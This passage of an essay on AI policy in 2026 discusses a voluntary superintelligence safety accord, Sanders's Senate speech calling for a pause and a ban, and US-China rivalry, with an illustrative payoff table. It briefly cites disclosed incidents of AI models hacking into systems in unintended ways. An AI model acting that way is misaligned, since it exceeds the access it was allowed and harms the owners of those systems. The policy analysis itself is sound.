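The incidents seem to have influenced the accord's text, in which the companies also promised to stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* links this wording to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. Amodei had been asking for outside testing since 2023, so his warnings alone had not been enough to produce such an agreement. But his September essay and Jacob Coxon's resignation may have added to the pressure, since both came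 between the attack and the accord.

The accord is much weaker than Amodei's plan, in which outside evaluators would have a desk, a staff badge and access to employees, and could publish unfavourable findings without the company's approval. Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will use. Its four layers of control also don't slow development down.

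In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Zachary Basu (2026) describes the result as self-regulation. Sacks presented the accord as proof that companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord allows for laws later. If it delays them, it will be a clearer case of companies benefiting from a rule than anything Amodei has proposed, and Nvidia and Meta will have benefited along with the companies that warn of extinction.

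### Sanders's emergency

The fear of extinction is clearest in Sanders's speech to the Senate on 2 December 2026, in which he called AI a "national emergency" and demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he told colleagues to listen to experts instead of to him, and cited Hinton's estimate of the risk of extinction. He also quoted Bengio, as well as Amodei and Musk, who both run the kind of company he wants to restrain. The warnings therefore gave him both an argument and authorities to cite for it.

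A year earlier, Sanders had already called for a pause, but on different grounds. Bowden, in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development*, describes a television interview in which Sanders asked what would happen to people without jobs and whether Musk, Zuckerberg and other billionaires cared. Fear of extinction can't explain why he first wanted a pause, though it may explain why he now also wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. Lost jobs would justify taxes or slower automation, but a ban makes more sense if a single superintelligent system could kill everyone.

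Other events made the speech timely. Sanders mentioned failures in air travel, banking and email, and a report from the British prime minister that there were more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. In late November, according to TechCentral.ie, *The Guardian* reported that AI might soon break the encryption that protects banks and governments. Even a senator who didn't believe AI could cause extinction could have called for emergency rules on this evidence alone.

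AI companies added to the alarm that week. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that, in addition to Amodei's essay, Altman and Brockman published a call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Some coverage made the companies sound more frightened than they were. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) says that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models. In fact, Anthropic had delayed training its next model and paused releases.

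Sanders plans to reintroduce his bill in January 2027. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, has pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. That favours the industry, because its lobbyists need only 41 senators to block a bill. A speech about extinction doesn't change that threshold, though the new Congress may hold more hearings and issue more subpoenas.

### The race with China

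Rivalry with China has been the main argument against slowing down. According to Fat Tail Daily, Trump called the AI leaders' proposal a conspiracy that favours China. China also rejected the warnings as fearmongering and malicious competition. Yet on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Officials usually prepare such summits well in advance, so Amodei's essay, then less than two weeks old, is unlikely to have been the main cause of the agreement.

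Warnings could still affect the race by changing what each side thinks it might lose. Suppose winning is worth 100 points to either country and a joint pause is worth 20 points to each. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. Any race also carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that harms both equally.

| Cost of a catastrophe | Both pause | Both race | Race while the other pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
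| 200 | 20 | 30 | 80 |
| 500 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 20 | −50 | 0 |

In the top row, both countries prefer racing to a joint pause. In the middle row, they would be better off if both paused, but each gains by cheating. In the bottom row, a catastrophe would be so bad that neither gains by cheating, and a pause can last if each trusts the other to keep to it. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a belief that AI might cause extinction could make an agreement possible, if both governments held it.

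The New Indian Express describes a more detailed model, by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, that includes the gap between the two sides and their uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In the situation that Amodei assumes, according to the newspaper, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. The newspaper criticizes Amodei for giving three paragraphs to restricting chips and only one sentence to sharing information with Beijing about incidents.

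Even two frightened governments would need a way to check each other's compliance. Amodei compares his proposed speed limit to the SALT agreements, which capped the number of American and Soviet nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.
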